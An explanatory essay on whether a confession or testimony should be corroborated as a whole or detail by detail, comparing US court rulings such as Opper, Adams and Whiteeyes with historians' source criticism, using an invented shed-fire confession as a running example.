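# Corroborating a Statement as a Whole or Detail by Detail

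## What it means to corroborate a statement

Corroboration is evidence from outside a statement that makes the statement, or a part of it, more likely to be true. Courts have rules about corroborating confessions, accomplice testimony, hearsay (a report of what someone said out of court) and tips from police informants. Corroboration also matters to historians when a chronicle is the only source for an event, to philosophers who study testimony, and now to developers of AI systems assessing what those systems report about themselves. In all these settings, people can usually check only part of a statement, and they disagree about what that part justifies believing about the rest.

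In an invented case, a shed in a timber yard burns down on a Tuesday night, and two days later a man tells the police: "I took the last bus to Mill Road. I climbed through a gap in the back fence. There was a green van next to the shed. Somebody had already cut the padlock on the shed door. I went in and set the place on fire with my lighter."

The police check what they can. Camera footage shows the man on the bus, and the fence has a gap. The owner of the yard remembers leaving a green van beside the shed, and officers find the cut padlock in the ashes. But nobody saw the man inside the shed, which had old wiring, and the fire destroyed any evidence of whether a short circuit or a lighter started it. Four of his five details are true. What may the police now believe about the fifth, that he started the fire?

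The four confirmed details would be true in each of three different accounts. The man may have set the fire. He may have crept into the shed to sleep and seen the wiring catch fire. Or he may have got off the bus, gone home, and later heard about the fence, the van and the padlock from a neighbour or the officer who questioned him. Confirming the details makes it hard to believe that he invented everything, but it does not by itself show which account is right.

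The claim about the lighter is the critical detail because it matters most to the decision and the police cannot check it directly. The bus, the fence, the van and the padlock are incidental details. Someone can check them, but they do not settle whether the claim about the lighter is true. These labels depend on the decision. For an insurer who wants to know only whether the owner kept the shed locked, the padlock is the critical detail and the lighter hardly matters.

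### The speaker, the statement and the single detail

The U.S. Supreme Court decided a similar case in *Draper v. United States* (1959). A paid informant named Hereford, whose tips had always proved accurate, told a federal narcotics agent that James Draper had gone to Chicago by train and would return to Denver on one of two mornings with three ounces of heroin. Hereford described Draper's build and clothes and said that he walked fast and would be carrying a tan zipper bag. On the second morning, the agent saw a man who exactly matched the description step off a Chicago train and walk quickly towards the exit. The agent had now confirmed everything except the heroin. He arrested Draper without a warrant and found it. The Court upheld the arrest, reasoning that because the agent had verified every other part of the tip, he had reasonable grounds to believe the "remaining unverified bit".

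The justices were deciding whether the agent had probable cause for an arrest, which they stressed takes much less than proof of guilt. Even so, Justice Byron White doubted their reasoning ten years later, in a concurring opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Spinelli v. United States*. He pointed out that nobody thought brisk walkers with zipper bags usually carry heroin, so the verified facts did not by themselves support the unverified one. They could support it only by showing that the informant was reliable, on the reasoning that someone who is right about some things is more probably right about others, and White was not sure that this follows.

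His doubt is easier to understand if we distinguish three things that people call "reliable". A speaker is reliable if he is honest and tends to know what he is talking about. A statement is reliable if, as a whole, it is a faithful account, neither made up nor garbled. A detail is reliable if there is good reason to think that this one claim is true. Evidence for any of these may bear on the others, but someone has to show how it does.

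White noted that under the Court's earlier decisions a magistrate may not issue a search warrant merely because an honest, experienced officer swears that a building contains illegal goods. The oath and the officer's good record are evidence of his honesty, but they don't show whether he saw the goods, inferred their presence from something else, or heard about them from a stranger. White thought that an informant's good record could show no more than an officer's.

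Corroborating the rest of a statement can also fail to support the remaining detail. White imagined an informant who reports gambling equipment in Apartment 607 and then describes Apartment 201 with perfect accuracy. This accuracy hardly makes him more believable about 607. In a harder case, the informant reports narcotics in a locked safe in Apartment 300, and the building's manager confirms everything he says about the apartment except what the safe contains. White doubted that this made the report of narcotics appreciably more believable either, since the informant could have heard about the safe from someone else or guessed what was in it.

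White did not think confirmation worthless. He granted that Draper's arrival, dress and gait "reinforced the honesty of the informant", who had plainly not made up his report. He also accepted that some details are so particular that only an observer, or someone close to one, is likely to have them. His objection was to treating a count of confirmed facts as if it answered the question of how the speaker came to know the last one. (The Court has since replaced the test for informants' tips that it applied in *Spinelli*, in *Illinois v. Gates*, in 1983, but White's distinctions do not depend on that test.)

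In the timber-yard case, the footage and the padlock support the statement as a whole, in the sense that they are evidence the man did not make it all up. They are only weak evidence of his general honesty. Whether they also support the detail about the lighter depends on how he learned the rest of what he reported.

### Evidence that is independent

Corroboration requires independent evidence, evidence that does not derive from the statement or from other uncorroborated statements by the same speaker. If the man from Mill Road told his sister the same story on Wednesday, her testimony shows that he has been consistent, but it still depends on his word.

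American military law has an explicit version of this requirement, set out in full in *United States v. Whiteeyes* (2022), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Prosecutors may not corroborate one confession with another that itself needs corroboration. The judges also explained how pieces of evidence can corroborate a confession together when one of them could not do so alone. Suppose a driver confesses to running a red light and hitting another car. A witness's statement that the driver owns a blue car does not corroborate the confession by itself. If a second witness says that the car that ran the light was blue, the first witness's statement helps corroborate the confession.

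Independence can also fail in a less obvious way, when the speaker learned a detail from someone else. The padlock in the ashes is independent evidence that someone cut the padlock, but it is evidence that the man was in the yard only if he learned about the padlock there. If the officer who questioned him let it slip, the detail is still true and still confirmed, but the match between his words and the ashes doesn't show that he was there. Contamination is the term for a detail entering a statement from the questioner or the news rather than from the speaker's own knowledge. The law professor Brandon Garrett uses the term in the title of his report, Garrett (2026), *Confession Contamination and DNA Exonerations, 1989-2025*.

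Garrett's report accompanies a database of people cleared by DNA tests after conviction, kept by the Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University. More than 100 of its 455 cases involve false confessions. Nearly all of those confessions contained details that prosecutors said only the culprit could have known. The database cannot show how often such details mislead, because it contains no true confessions to compare with the false ones. But it does show that a confession can contain many details that seem to be inside knowledge even though the person who confessed did not commit the crime.

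### Why courts want support for a confession

The classic American account of why a confession needs corroboration, even though few people would expect anyone to confess falsely, is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. United States* (1954), a tax case. Smith acquired a racing-news service in late 1945, and over the next four years he and his wife grew visibly rich. The government calculated that they had understated their income by more than $190,000. That calculation was valid only if Smith had not been holding large savings from earlier years, and to show this the government relied partly on a signed list of assets he had given its agents. The question was whether a court could use the list against him without other evidence.

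The justices said no, for several reasons. Police may coerce a confession or induce it with promises. Separate rules keep involuntary confessions from the jury, but the accused may be unable to prove what happened in the interview room. Even a legally voluntary statement may come from someone under the pressure of an investigation, whose words reflect "strain and confusion" more than a clear memory. Some people also confess falsely of their own accord, and the Court cited a note in the Indiana Law Journal's *Volume 28* (1953) on this point. The Court reasoned that judges, police officers and doctors know these things from experience, but the average juror does not. It added that good law enforcement requires the police to investigate beyond the words of the accused.

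Later research supports the Court. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0*, a scientific review (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025), uses a classification of false confessions from 1985 that closely matches the Court's worries in *Smith*.

- Compliant confessions come from people who know that they are innocent and give in to escape the pressure. Five teenagers confessed after long interrogations in the Central Park jogger case of 1989 and retracted at once. Juries convicted them all the same, and their exoneration came only in 2002.
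- Internalized confessions come from people who grow confused enough to believe that they may be guilty. In 1973 interrogators told Peter Reilly, aged 18, that he had failed an infallible polygraph test about his mother's murder. Some hours later he said that it "really looks like I did it", and later still he described a vivid and false memory of cutting her throat.
- Voluntary confessions come without any prompting from the police. About 200 people claimed to have kidnapped Charles Lindbergh's infant son in 1932. Some such people want notoriety or punishment, and some cannot tell fantasy from fact, but the commonest motive may be to shield the real offender.

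Illness and medication, like pressure from an interrogator, can lead a person to confess falsely. The Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes Sandra Hemme, who served 43 years for murder. A Missouri court convicted her in 1985 based entirely on false confessions she had made in a state psychiatric hospital while heavily medicated and in severe pain.

Kassin and colleagues cite a national registry of more than 3,600 American exonerations since 1989, in which 13% of the wrongly convicted people had themselves confessed. In 2024, 15% of exonerations involved false confessions, according to MSUToday (2025), Michigan State University's news service. These are shares of known wrongful convictions. Nobody knows what share of confessions are false, because the registries leave out everyone whose innocence emerged before trial or has never emerged.

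Whether a statement is voluntary and whether it is true are separate findings. Even if a judge is satisfied that nobody threatened the man from Mill Road, he may still be lying to protect his brother.

The reasons in *Smith* all concern false acceptance, or accepting a claim that is false. The opposite error is false rejection, or refusing a claim that is true. If the man did burn down the shed and the court disregards his confession because nothing else points to the lighter, a guilty man goes free. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this error too. It warned that a corroboration rule takes part of the decision away from the jury, so judges should take care that the restrictions do not exceed the dangers that prompted them.

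The justices found grounds to doubt the accuracy of Smith's list, since it put his assets at the start of the period at about $15,000 and the government's figure was about $36,000. They still let the jury rely on one thing the list implied, that Smith had no large hidden savings at the outset. An agent's account of Smith's earlier work, including some years in a shop at $40 a week, also suggested this, but the agent had it from Smith himself, so it needed support too. Smith's tax history provided that support, since for most of the preceding decade he had filed no return or had owed no tax. A court may thus use a detail from a statement that is unreliable as a whole, and an otherwise accurate statement may contain a false detail.

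### Being heard, being weighed and being enough

Legal arguments about corroboration often go wrong because "accepting" a confession can mean several things. A judge may have to decide whether the jury hears the statement, which lawyers call admissibility. The jurors who hear it must decide how much weight, if any, it deserves. Sufficiency is whether all the evidence together, including the statement, is enough to convict.

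The military rule in *Whiteeyes* separates these decisions. The judge alone decides whether there is enough corroboration to admit the confession. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces describes this threshold as low, and its earlier decisions called the necessary amount "slight". The members of the court-martial, who act as the jury, may then consider the amount and type of corroboration when they weigh the confession. Slight corroboration is therefore enough to admit a confession in a military court, but conviction still requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

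In a separate opinion in *Whiteeyes*, Judge Liam Hardy observed that some American jurisdictions make corroboration a condition of admissibility and others treat it as a matter of sufficiency. His own opinion is not consistent in its terms, since it contrasts admissibility with sufficiency and a few lines later describes the rule in civilian federal courts as one about weight. In *Smith*, the defendant argued that an agent had tricked him into handing over the list, and the trial judge told the jurors to disregard it if they agreed. Whether other evidence supported the list was a separate issue. The justices held that the supporting evidence need not prove the crime by itself, provided that it is substantial and that the evidence as a whole proves guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

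Courts also differ over what the supporting evidence must support. Under the old corpus delicti rule, it had to show that the crime occurred, which is hard to apply to tax evasion because that crime leaves no physical result such as a body or a burnt building. More broadly, people disagree, in court and outside it, over three standards. Under the overall-trustworthiness standard, whose best-known wording comes from *Opper v. United States* (1954), people may accept the whole statement once independent evidence tends to show that it is trustworthy, even if some details stay unconfirmed. Under the detail-by-detail standard, they may accept each important detail only if independent evidence supports it. Under the disputed-point standard, the evidence must bear on the particular point for which they are using the statement, but it need not cover every detail.

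## The case for corroborating each important detail

### One fact that needs outside support

The simplest way to be strict about a confession is to require independent evidence for one fact in it. The corpus delicti rule (Latin for "body of the crime") requires prosecutors to have independent evidence that somebody committed the crime before a confession can support a conviction. The evidence need not show who did it.

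Lawyers usually trace the rule to an English case of 1661, retold in the Minnesota Supreme Court's *State v. Holl* (2021). William Harrison vanished, and his servant John Perry confessed under interrogation to murdering him. Nobody found a body. The court convicted Perry on his confession alone, and he was executed along with his mother and brother, whom he had implicated. A few years later Harrison came back and said he had been kidnapped and sold into slavery. The judges in *State v. McGill* treat the story as legal lore, but add that a notorious Vermont trial of 1819 nearly repeated it and drew American attention to the rule.

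In the timber-yard case, the rule makes the outcome depend on the old wiring. Nobody doubts that the shed burned, but that alone is not evidence of arson. In a 1915 Minnesota arson case, the judges required independent evidence that someone had set the fire on purpose. The bus footage, the gap in the fence and the van are irrelevant to whether the fire was deliberate. The cut padlock suggests a break-in, but someone might break into a shed only to sleep there. If the police find nothing more, the man cannot be convicted of arson, even though four of his five details are true.

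*Holl* shows how narrowly a court may define the fact that needs corroboration. Bryan Holl told the police that he had sexually abused his young stepdaughter several times, including once while they were scouting for deer. Prosecutors charged that incident as a separate offence. The girl testified vividly about other assaults but never mentioned this one. A jury convicted Holl on all five counts, and he appealed.

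The State argued that the evidence of the other assaults corroborated Holl's confession to this one. The Minnesota Supreme Court disagreed, holding that each charged offence needs its own independent evidence and that proof of other offences is not enough. The girl had also described an assault in Holl's truck during duck season, and the State suggested that she had confused the two hunting trips. The judges found that her account differed too much from his confession in where the assault happened and what Holl did. They also gave no weight to the absence of coercion, because it is not evidence that the offence happened.

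The judges kept the rule because of the wording of a statute. Under a section of the Minnesota Statutes, *Confession, Inadmissible When* (2023), a confession cannot support a conviction without "evidence that the offense charged has been committed". That wording has hardly changed since 1851. Two earlier Minnesota decisions had referred instead to the trustworthiness of the confession, but the judges refused to add a trustworthiness test that was not in the text. They acknowledged sound policy reasons on both sides and left the choice to the legislature. Because the judges relied on the statute's wording, *Holl* is good evidence of what the Minnesota rule is but little evidence that the rule is wise.

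The Supreme Court of Washington's *State v. Ray* (1996) also rests mostly on authority, nearly a century of precedent, but it contains a better argument. One night Eric Ray's three-year-old daughter asked for a glass of water, and he got up to get it. He came back to bed crying and woke his wife, who ran to check on the child. He then made an emergency call to the therapist treating him for sexual deviancy. He told his wife, the therapist and later the police that he had made the girl touch him sexually. She was too young to testify.

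Ray's three accounts agreed with each other, but none could corroborate another because all of them were his. The judges thought the other evidence suggested that "something out of the ordinary occurred", but not that a crime had. Ray's distress could have come from unfulfilled urges, a nightmare or a "subjective sense of guilt". In Washington, a court may not consider a confession until the independent evidence meets the rule, and evidence that fits an innocent explanation as reasonably as a criminal one does not meet it. The judges upheld the dismissal of the charge.

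The argument rests on the remark about guilt. Justice Talmadge agreed with the result under existing law but urged the court to abandon the rule in future cases, calling it an anachronism, partly because the police must now warn suspects of their right to silence and to a lawyer. Those warnings protect people from interrogators but don't help someone who feels guilty about an act he only imagined or feared. Nobody was interrogating Ray when he woke his wife. *Exhuming the body of the corpus delicti rule* (2007), a philosophical defence, likewise describes the rule as protection for people who confess to fictitious crimes.

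Most of the false confessions that worry critics are to real crimes. The corpus delicti rule requires independent evidence that a crime occurred. Someone did kidnap the Lindbergh baby, so the rule would not have prevented the conviction of any of the people who claimed to have done it. North Carolina's highest court observed in 1985 that the rule does nothing to ensure that the person confessing is the guilty one. If it is dangerous to take the speaker's word that a crime occurred, it is also dangerous to take his word that he was there or that he committed it.

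### Four facts out of five

For a time, American military courts applied that reasoning to every important fact in a confession. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces stated this detail-by-detail standard most fully in *United States v. Adams* (2015).

A soldier whom the court calls DT told Army investigators that he and Specialist Matthew Adams had robbed a local drug dealer of cocaine, and that Adams had a weapon and cocaine at home. Agents searched the house and found a .40 calibre Smith & Wesson "Sigma" handgun but no cocaine. Adams then signed a sworn statement saying that a dealer named Ootz had cheated him before and that DT gave him the idea of robbing Ootz. He said they met Ootz at a Walmart, had him drive to a Microtel (a budget hotel) and got into his car, supposedly to buy $220 worth of drugs. Adams had only $80 on him, "cause we were gonna rob him". An argument began,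 Adams waved the gun, DT grabbed the cocaine, and they drove back to base with a third accomplice.

According to the confession, three people besides Adams were in the car. The prosecution called none of them to testify. It relied on two agents, who agreed that Ootz was a former soldier but gave him different first names. One agent had found him in the investigators' case files, which listed him as a reported drug dealer. She had not heard of him until the day of Adams's interview. The agents also disagreed about which town the Walmart was in, though one testified that it was near a Microtel.

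The military judge excluded one part of Adams's confession because it lacked corroboration. He admitted the rest because the handgun matched Adams's account and the two businesses existed where he said they were. The court-martial convicted Adams of larceny, and the Army's appeals court affirmed, counting the dealer's name as another corroborating fact.

The higher court reversed the conviction by three votes to two. It relied on the wording of Military Rule of Evidence 304(c), which had stayed the same in substance since 1969 (an amendment replaced it in 2016). Under that text, a court-martial could consider a confession only if independent evidence "corroborates the essential facts admitted to justify sufficiently an inference of their truth". If the evidence supported only some of the essential facts, the court-martial could use the confession only for those facts.

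The majority explained that which facts are essential varies from case to case. The court's earlier decisions had counted the time and place of the crime, the persons involved, access, opportunity, method and motive. The majority then went through Adams's confession.

| Fact in the confession | Independent evidence at trial | Majority's view |
|---|---|---|
| Adams had a .40 calibre Smith & Wesson | Agents found a matching handgun in his house | Corroborated |
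| The victim was a dealer named Ootz | An agent found an Ootz in the case files | Left undecided |
| The robbery took place around a Walmart and a Microtel | Both existed, close together | Left undecided |
| Adams's motive, intent, access and opportunity | None | Unsupported |
| The accomplices | None | Unsupported |
| The drug was cocaine | None | Unsupported |
| The date | None | Unsupported |
| Adams waved the gun while DT took the cocaine | None | Unsupported |

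The majority did not need to decide whether the evidence supported the place and the victim. Even if it supported both, those facts and a handgun could not sustain a conviction for larceny without other direct evidence of a crime.

The military judge had in effect treated the confession as a whole, and the majority told judges not to do that. It held that there is no "tipping point" at which enough corroborated facts make the rest admissible. If independent evidence supports four of five essential facts, the judge must admit those four and exclude the fifth. If all five details given by the man from Mill Road are essential facts, the court-martial would hear about the bus, the fence, the van and the padlock, but not about the lighter.

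The standard is less severe than it may sound. The military rule left out the word "substantial", which the U.S. Supreme Court had used in *Opper*, and slight evidence is still enough. The majority insisted that this evidence concern the fact in question.

### Why support for one fact may not extend to another

*Adams* rests on the principle that trustworthiness shown in one part of a statement may not be extended to another part. The majority said this in a footnote disagreeing with the two dissenting judges, who would have inferred the theft from the trustworthiness of the rest of the statement. The majority relied on the text of the rule, which it said "expressly rejects" such extrapolation.

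A better reason is that Adams could have included all three confirmed facts in a false confession as easily as in a true one. Suppose he never robbed anybody and confessed to a robbery that did not happen. He would still have described his own gun correctly. By his own account he had dealt with Ootz before, so he would have known the name, and anyone stationed nearby could have known about the Walmart and the Microtel. A contaminated confession can also be false and still contain accurate details, because those details come from the police or the news instead of the speaker's own life.

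Historians reached this conclusion about documents long before the military courts reached it about confessions. In *Introduction to the Study of History*, Langlois and Seignobos (1898) observed that nobody can compose a narrative entirely of falsehoods. Even a liar has to set his events somewhere, so he surrounds them with "a framework of truth" made of places, objects and customs that everyone around him knows and that he has no reason to misstate. A historian can therefore often trust these details even when the main story is false.

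One accurate claim in a statement does not guarantee that the others are accurate, because the speaker's motives and sources of knowledge differ from claim to claim. The man from Mill Road has no reason to lie about where a van stood, but he has a strong reason to lie about who held the lighter if he is protecting his brother.

Langlois and Seignobos turned the point into a procedure. The historian first gathers what is known about the document and its author, including his interests, prejudices and means of information. Then he takes the text apart. He ignores the author's arrangement and literary effects, reduces the document to a series of plain factual statements, and questions each of them separately:

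- Could the author have had any reason to lie about this particular fact? A lie is less likely if the fact embarrasses him, if his readers could easily have caught him out, or if he did not care about it either way.
- Could he have been mistaken? It is hard to be wrong about the existence of a city or a long war, and easy to be wrong about a detail of a private conversation.
- Did the fact surprise him? People seldom report something contrary to their own expectations unless they have observed it.

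Each statement ends up with its own label, such as worthless, suspect, probably true or of unknown value. Louis Gottschalk's *Understanding History* (1950) likewise advises historians to judge each detail separately, however credible the author is in general.

Langlois and Seignobos warned that historians tend to believe a statement that discredits the person who makes it, even though that person may have thought it flattering. The warning applies directly to confessions. Their example is Charles IX of France, who declared himself responsible for the St Bartholomew's Day massacre. He meant this as a boast, but some readers had taken it for a confession.

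They were equally critical of readers who strike out the impossible parts of a legend and keep the rest as history. They wrote that one might as well remove the cat from *Puss in Boots* and keep his master, the Marquis of Carabas, as a historical character. The marquis could have existed, but removing the cat adds no evidence that he did. Likewise, nothing in the timber-yard story is impossible, but that is no reason to believe the part about the lighter.

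The historians' rule requires judging each detail separately, but unlike the rule in *Adams*, it does not require outside evidence for every one. For an ordinary fact, Langlois and Seignobos insisted on several independent observations, since a single document is "never enough to establish that fact". But they accepted that historians rely on one source for obvious matters that the author had no reason to distort. Much of what we know about the institutions of the Gauls and Germans comes from Caesar and Tacitus alone. A historian can also mark a claim "probably true", whereas the judge in *Adams* had to admit each fact or cut it.

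The historical method therefore supports the main idea of the detail-by-detail standard but only some of its strictness. The details that a historian may accept from one source are mostly incidental. Critical details are usually the ones the speaker had most reason to misstate, and for those Langlois and Seignobos would want another witness, as the majority in *Adams* did.

### What counts as one detail

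Anyone who applies the standard has to decide how to divide the statement into details. The man from Mill Road said, "Somebody had already cut the padlock on the shed door." That could count as one detail or as three: the padlock was cut, somebody other than the speaker cut it, and this happened before he arrived. The padlock in the ashes supports only the first of these. A judge will probably call the sentence corroborated if she treats it as one detail, but will remove most of it if she treats it as three.

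The same difficulty affects the undecided points in *Adams*. If the detail is that there was a Walmart near a Microtel, the agent's testimony supports it completely, but if it is that Adams met Ootz at that Walmart, her testimony barely supports it, because the store would have been there whether or not they met. The handgun raises the same problem. Finding it in the house showed that Adams owned it, but the military judge used it to support the claim that he had waved it at Ootz. The majority treated the waving as a separate fact with no support.

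Refusing to recognise a tipping point removes one version of the problem. If corroborating four facts out of five were enough to admit a whole confession, a prosecutor could raise the proportion by splitting the corroborated facts into smaller ones. The bus could become a bus, a route and a time of night. Under the majority's rule, splitting achieves nothing because the lighter still needs its own corroboration, however many other facts are corroborated.

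How a judge splits the unconfirmed parts still matters. The more finely the judge divides them, the more evidence the prosecution needs, and there is no natural place to stop. If the judge divides them so coarsely that "he burned down the shed" is a single detail, evidence of the fence and the padlock might seem to support it, and the standard becomes much weaker.

The Minnesota Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in *State v. Hill* (2025). Nicholas Hill had visited an apartment building several times. On the last visit he brought a knife and asked a manager to show him an empty unit, where he pushed her into a closet and choked her. He let her go after she told him to stop. Nothing he said or did during the attack was openly sexual, but he later told the police that he had been thinking about raping her, and prosecutors charged him with attempted rape.

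The Minnesota Court of Appeals divided the crime into two elements, the intention to rape and a substantial step towards doing so, and required independent evidence of each. It found no such evidence of intention and reversed Hill's conviction. The Minnesota Supreme Court restored the conviction, subject to Hill's remaining arguments. It held that the evidence only had to "reasonably tend" to prove the charged crime as a whole, not each element by itself. It found that the repeated visits, the knife, the locked door and the choking met this standard and also allowed an inference about Hill's intention.

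In Minnesota, the unit that needs corroboration is the charged offence, which is easier to identify than an "essential fact". But that unit depends on how prosecutors write the charge. In *Holl*, the first complaint contained one count covering repeated abuse over almost three years. The deer-scouting incident needed its own corroboration only once the later complaint charged it as a separate offence.

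### Who decides which details are essential

The detail-by-detail standard would be unworkable if it covered every detail. No one needs independent evidence that Adams bought his gun in Pennsylvania, for example. Under *Adams*, the military judge must therefore decide which details matter, by examining the support for each essential fact the prosecution wants to use.

The standard gives limited guidance. The majority took its list of essential facts from earlier decisions and added that the list varies with the case. When it turned to Adams's confession, it also counted his intent and the kind of property stolen, which were not on its list. The two dissenters reviewed the same evidence and concluded that only the theft lacked support. Five experienced judges disagreed this much about one short confession, so the standard is less certain than its example of four corroborated facts out of five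 suggests.

Asking what would follow if a detail were false could make the choice less arbitrary. If DT took no cocaine from Ootz, Adams is not guilty of stealing it. If they took it on February 27 rather than February 28, he probably still is. Under this test, the act is essential, the date usually is not, and motive is essential only when something depends on it. The test would shorten the majority's list but keep the fact for which the agents had no evidence.

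### What a corroborated confession adds

A more basic objection is that the standard makes confessions pointless, because prosecutors who already have independent evidence of every essential fact don't need one. Chief Judge Baker, dissenting in *Adams*, called such a confession a "redundant supplement" to the rest of the case.

Requiring corroboration for each important detail does not make a confession redundant, because each detail needs only enough evidence to justify an inference, not independent proof. Suppose the police find the melted casing of a cheap lighter in the ashes of the shed. This is weak evidence of arson, since anyone who worked in the yard might have dropped it. But it may be enough to corroborate the detail about the lighter, which would let the jury hear the man say that he used one to start the fire. Without the confession, the jury could never have convicted him on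 the casing.

A confession can also connect otherwise separate facts. A gun in a soldier's house, a drug dealer in a case file and a hotel beside a shop do not indicate a robbery until someone explains how they are connected. The standard allows this only if the explanation has some independent support, which it lacked in *Adams*.

Under this standard, a confession can no longer supply an essential fact for which there is no other evidence. That is a real loss, and it is greatest when the crime leaves no trace. The extent of the loss in *Adams* is less certain, because the prosecution had not called any of the other people in the car. The majority set the conviction aside but left the Army free to hold a new hearing, for which prosecutors could try to find a witness to the theft.

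## The case for corroborating the statement as a whole

### Two sentences in *Opper*

The overall-trustworthiness standard takes its wording from *Opper v. United States* (1954), a U.S. Supreme Court bribery case. Opper was a subcontractor whose goggles the Air Force had rejected for its survival kits. An Air Force employee named Hollifield pushed for the goggles to be reconsidered, and the Air Force recommended them eleven days after the rejection. Opper later told the FBI that he had given Hollifield $1,000 in cash in Chicago and another $200 about two weeks later. He insisted that the money was a loan and that he had asked for nothing in return.

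The prosecution had independent evidence consistent with the larger payment. Someone had telephoned Opper from Hollifield's home, Hollifield had an airline ticket to Chicago for the next day, and two days after the flight Opper cashed a cheque for $1,000. The prosecution also had independent evidence of what Hollifield had done for the goggles. The justices had to decide how much independent evidence a jury needs before it can rely on a defendant's own words.

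Lower federal courts disagreed about what corroboration a confession needs. The strictest required substantial independent evidence of the whole corpus delicti. Others accepted evidence that concerned the corpus delicti and also strengthened the confession. The most lenient accepted any evidence that strengthened the confession, even if it did not concern the corpus delicti. The Supreme Court found it hard to tell whether these courts differed in principle or only in expression, and it stated its own rule in two sentences a few lines apart. In one, it required "substantial independent evidence which would tend to establish the trustworthiness of the statement". In the other, it wrote that corroboration is enough when it supports "the essential facts admitted" well enough for a jury to infer that they are true.

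The trustworthiness sentence is about the statement as a whole, and the essential-facts sentence is about particular facts in it. The justices did not explain how the two fit together, and in Opper's case they did not have to. The prosecution needed one fact from his statement, the payment. The call, the ticket and the cheque all supported that fact, and so made the statement more trustworthy too. The two sentences lead to different results only when nothing outside the statement directly supports the fact the prosecution needs, as with the theft in *Adams* or the lighter in the timber yard.

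Later courts and rule-makers built on whichever sentence they preferred. The military rule of 1969 closely followed the essential-facts sentence, and the majority in *Adams* derived its fact-by-fact test from that text. Most civilian courts that followed *Opper* started from the trustworthiness sentence, but they did not agree on its meaning either. The judges in the Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. LaRosa* (2013) called the justices' pronouncements "cryptic" and collected several readings from the federal appeals courts:

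- In 2010 one court explained that if a man admits driving a car with an illegal shotgun in the trunk, evidence that he drove that car is enough.
- Another court treated some confessions as so reliable in themselves that they are "self-corroborating".
- A third, in 1992, required evidence that the conduct at the core of the crime had occurred, as well as evidence that the confession was trustworthy.

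The shotgun example is the most favorable to the prosecution. Driving the car is an incidental detail, and the critical detail, the gun in the trunk, is supported only by the general credibility of the man who admitted it. The 1992 reading comes close to restoring the corpus delicti rule.

*Opper* also shows that accepting a statement as a whole does not mean believing all of it. The jurors evidently believed Opper about the money but not about the loan. Under the overall-trustworthiness standard, they may use any part of a corroborated statement without having to accept all of it.

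### Chief Judge Baker's dissent in *Adams*

The best short argument for the standard is Chief Judge Baker's dissent in *Adams*, the United States Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces case about the robbed cocaine dealer. Baker began with the purpose of corroboration, which is to guard against false confessions. He cited dangers like those in *Smith* and added one peculiar to the armed forces, that a difference in rank may lead a soldier to confess falsely. If false confessions are the danger, the judge needs to know whether this confession is trustworthy, and evidence about some of its facts may be enough to show that it is. Baker would then let a court infer facts for which it has no other evidence, including that somebody committed a crime.

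He thought the majority had brought back the corpus delicti rule while claiming to reject it. In his view, only the theft lacked support, and a drug dealer is unlikely to tell the police that someone has stolen his cocaine. He also called a fully confirmed confession redundant and objected that prosecutors could no longer use a confession to supply essential facts they might have no other way of knowing.

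Baker did not want courts to accept confessions easily. In *Seay*, which the same court decided in 2004, a man had confessed to stealing a wallet, and the judges found corroboration in the fact that the victim's body had no wallet on it. Baker had not joined that decision, and in *Adams* he called it the opposite extreme. When a conviction depends entirely on a confession, he wrote, the court's inquiry should be "rigorous and searching".

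Baker considered the dealer's unusual name, Ootz, the most important point because Adams was unlikely to have made it up and then found that it belonged to a local dealer. He also counted the handgun and some drug equipment found in the house, but gave less weight to the existence of the Walmart and the Microtel. Someone inventing a robbery near that base might set it at the Walmart but would be very unlikely to invent a victim called Ootz, so Baker was right not to simply count the confirmed details.

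The name is strong evidence that Adams did not make up the victim, but much weaker evidence that Adams robbed him. Adams said he already knew Ootz, so he could have named him without robbing him. To infer the theft from the name, Baker had to assume that a man who tells the truth about his victim and his gun is probably telling the truth about what he did with them. That may well be right, but it depends on whether Adams had a reason to confess to a robbery that never happened. The majority identified no such reason, and Baker did not discuss what it might have been.

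### The reversal of *Adams*

Baker's view became the military rule in little more than a year. In 2015 Congress directed the President to bring the military rule into line with practice in the civilian federal courts, as far as he considered practicable. In May 2016 Executive Order 13730 replaced the text the majority had relied on. The new rule uses the trustworthiness sentence from *Opper* without the word "substantial". It adds that a court-martial may consider a confession "in its entirety" even if prosecutors have not independently proved every element or fact in it.

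*United States v. Berry* (2017), from the U.S. Air Force Court of Criminal Appeals, shows the difference. An airman admitted hiding his phone in a colleague's room to film her undressing, and said he had deleted the video without watching it. The colleague had seen the phone pointing at her and later recognised it as his, but a forensic examination found no recording. At the trial in 2015, when *Adams* was still the law, the military judge found support for an attempt to film her but none for the claim that the phone had recorded her. He therefore used the confession only to prove the attempt, and convicted the airman of that. The appeals judges upheld the conviction and noted that the executive order had since made the analysis in *Adams* moot for current trials. Under the new text, the judge could also have considered the admission about the recording.

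Engel (2019), in *Military Law—Redefining Corroboration*, concludes that Congress acted to limit the effect of *Adams* on sexual assault prosecutions, and that the new rule overturns *Adams* and probably restores the earlier law. If he is right about the motive, the reversal shows that Congress was worried about false rejection in a class of cases that often have no witness except the victim. It is not evidence that judges can safely infer one fact from the truth of others.

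The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces explained in *Whiteeyes* how a military judge should apply the new text:

1. The judge checks that each piece of evidence is independent, and excludes any other confession by the accused that itself needs corroboration.
2. The judge decides whether each piece raises an inference that the confession is true. A piece may do so only in combination with another, as the driver's blue car does in the court's red-light example.
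3. The judge decides whether all these pieces together tend to establish that the confession is trustworthy. If they do, the members of the court-martial may consider all of it.

A fact with no support of its own can reach the members if the evidence for other facts is good enough. But the judges called both the second and the third threshold low, and the way they applied the test shows how low they can be. A soldier had confessed to abusing a small child in his care, and no direct evidence supported his confession. The judges relied on changes in the child's behaviour, remarks the soldier had made about her, and his description of the room and a particular piece of furniture. A defence expert had said the behaviour could have other causes. The judges had reservations about the description, since the soldier looked after the child in that room anyway. They called it "a close call" and relied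 on the mother's testimony that the furniture had moved around the house but was in that room at the relevant time.

Judge Hardy thought these three pieces were not enough. He agreed with the result only because he would also have counted evidence of the soldier's motive and intent, which came from what the soldier had told investigators in an earlier interview. The majority left open whether a court may use such statements as corroboration. Hardy's solution is hard to reconcile with the reason for requiring independent evidence, because it lets one of a suspect's own statements corroborate another.

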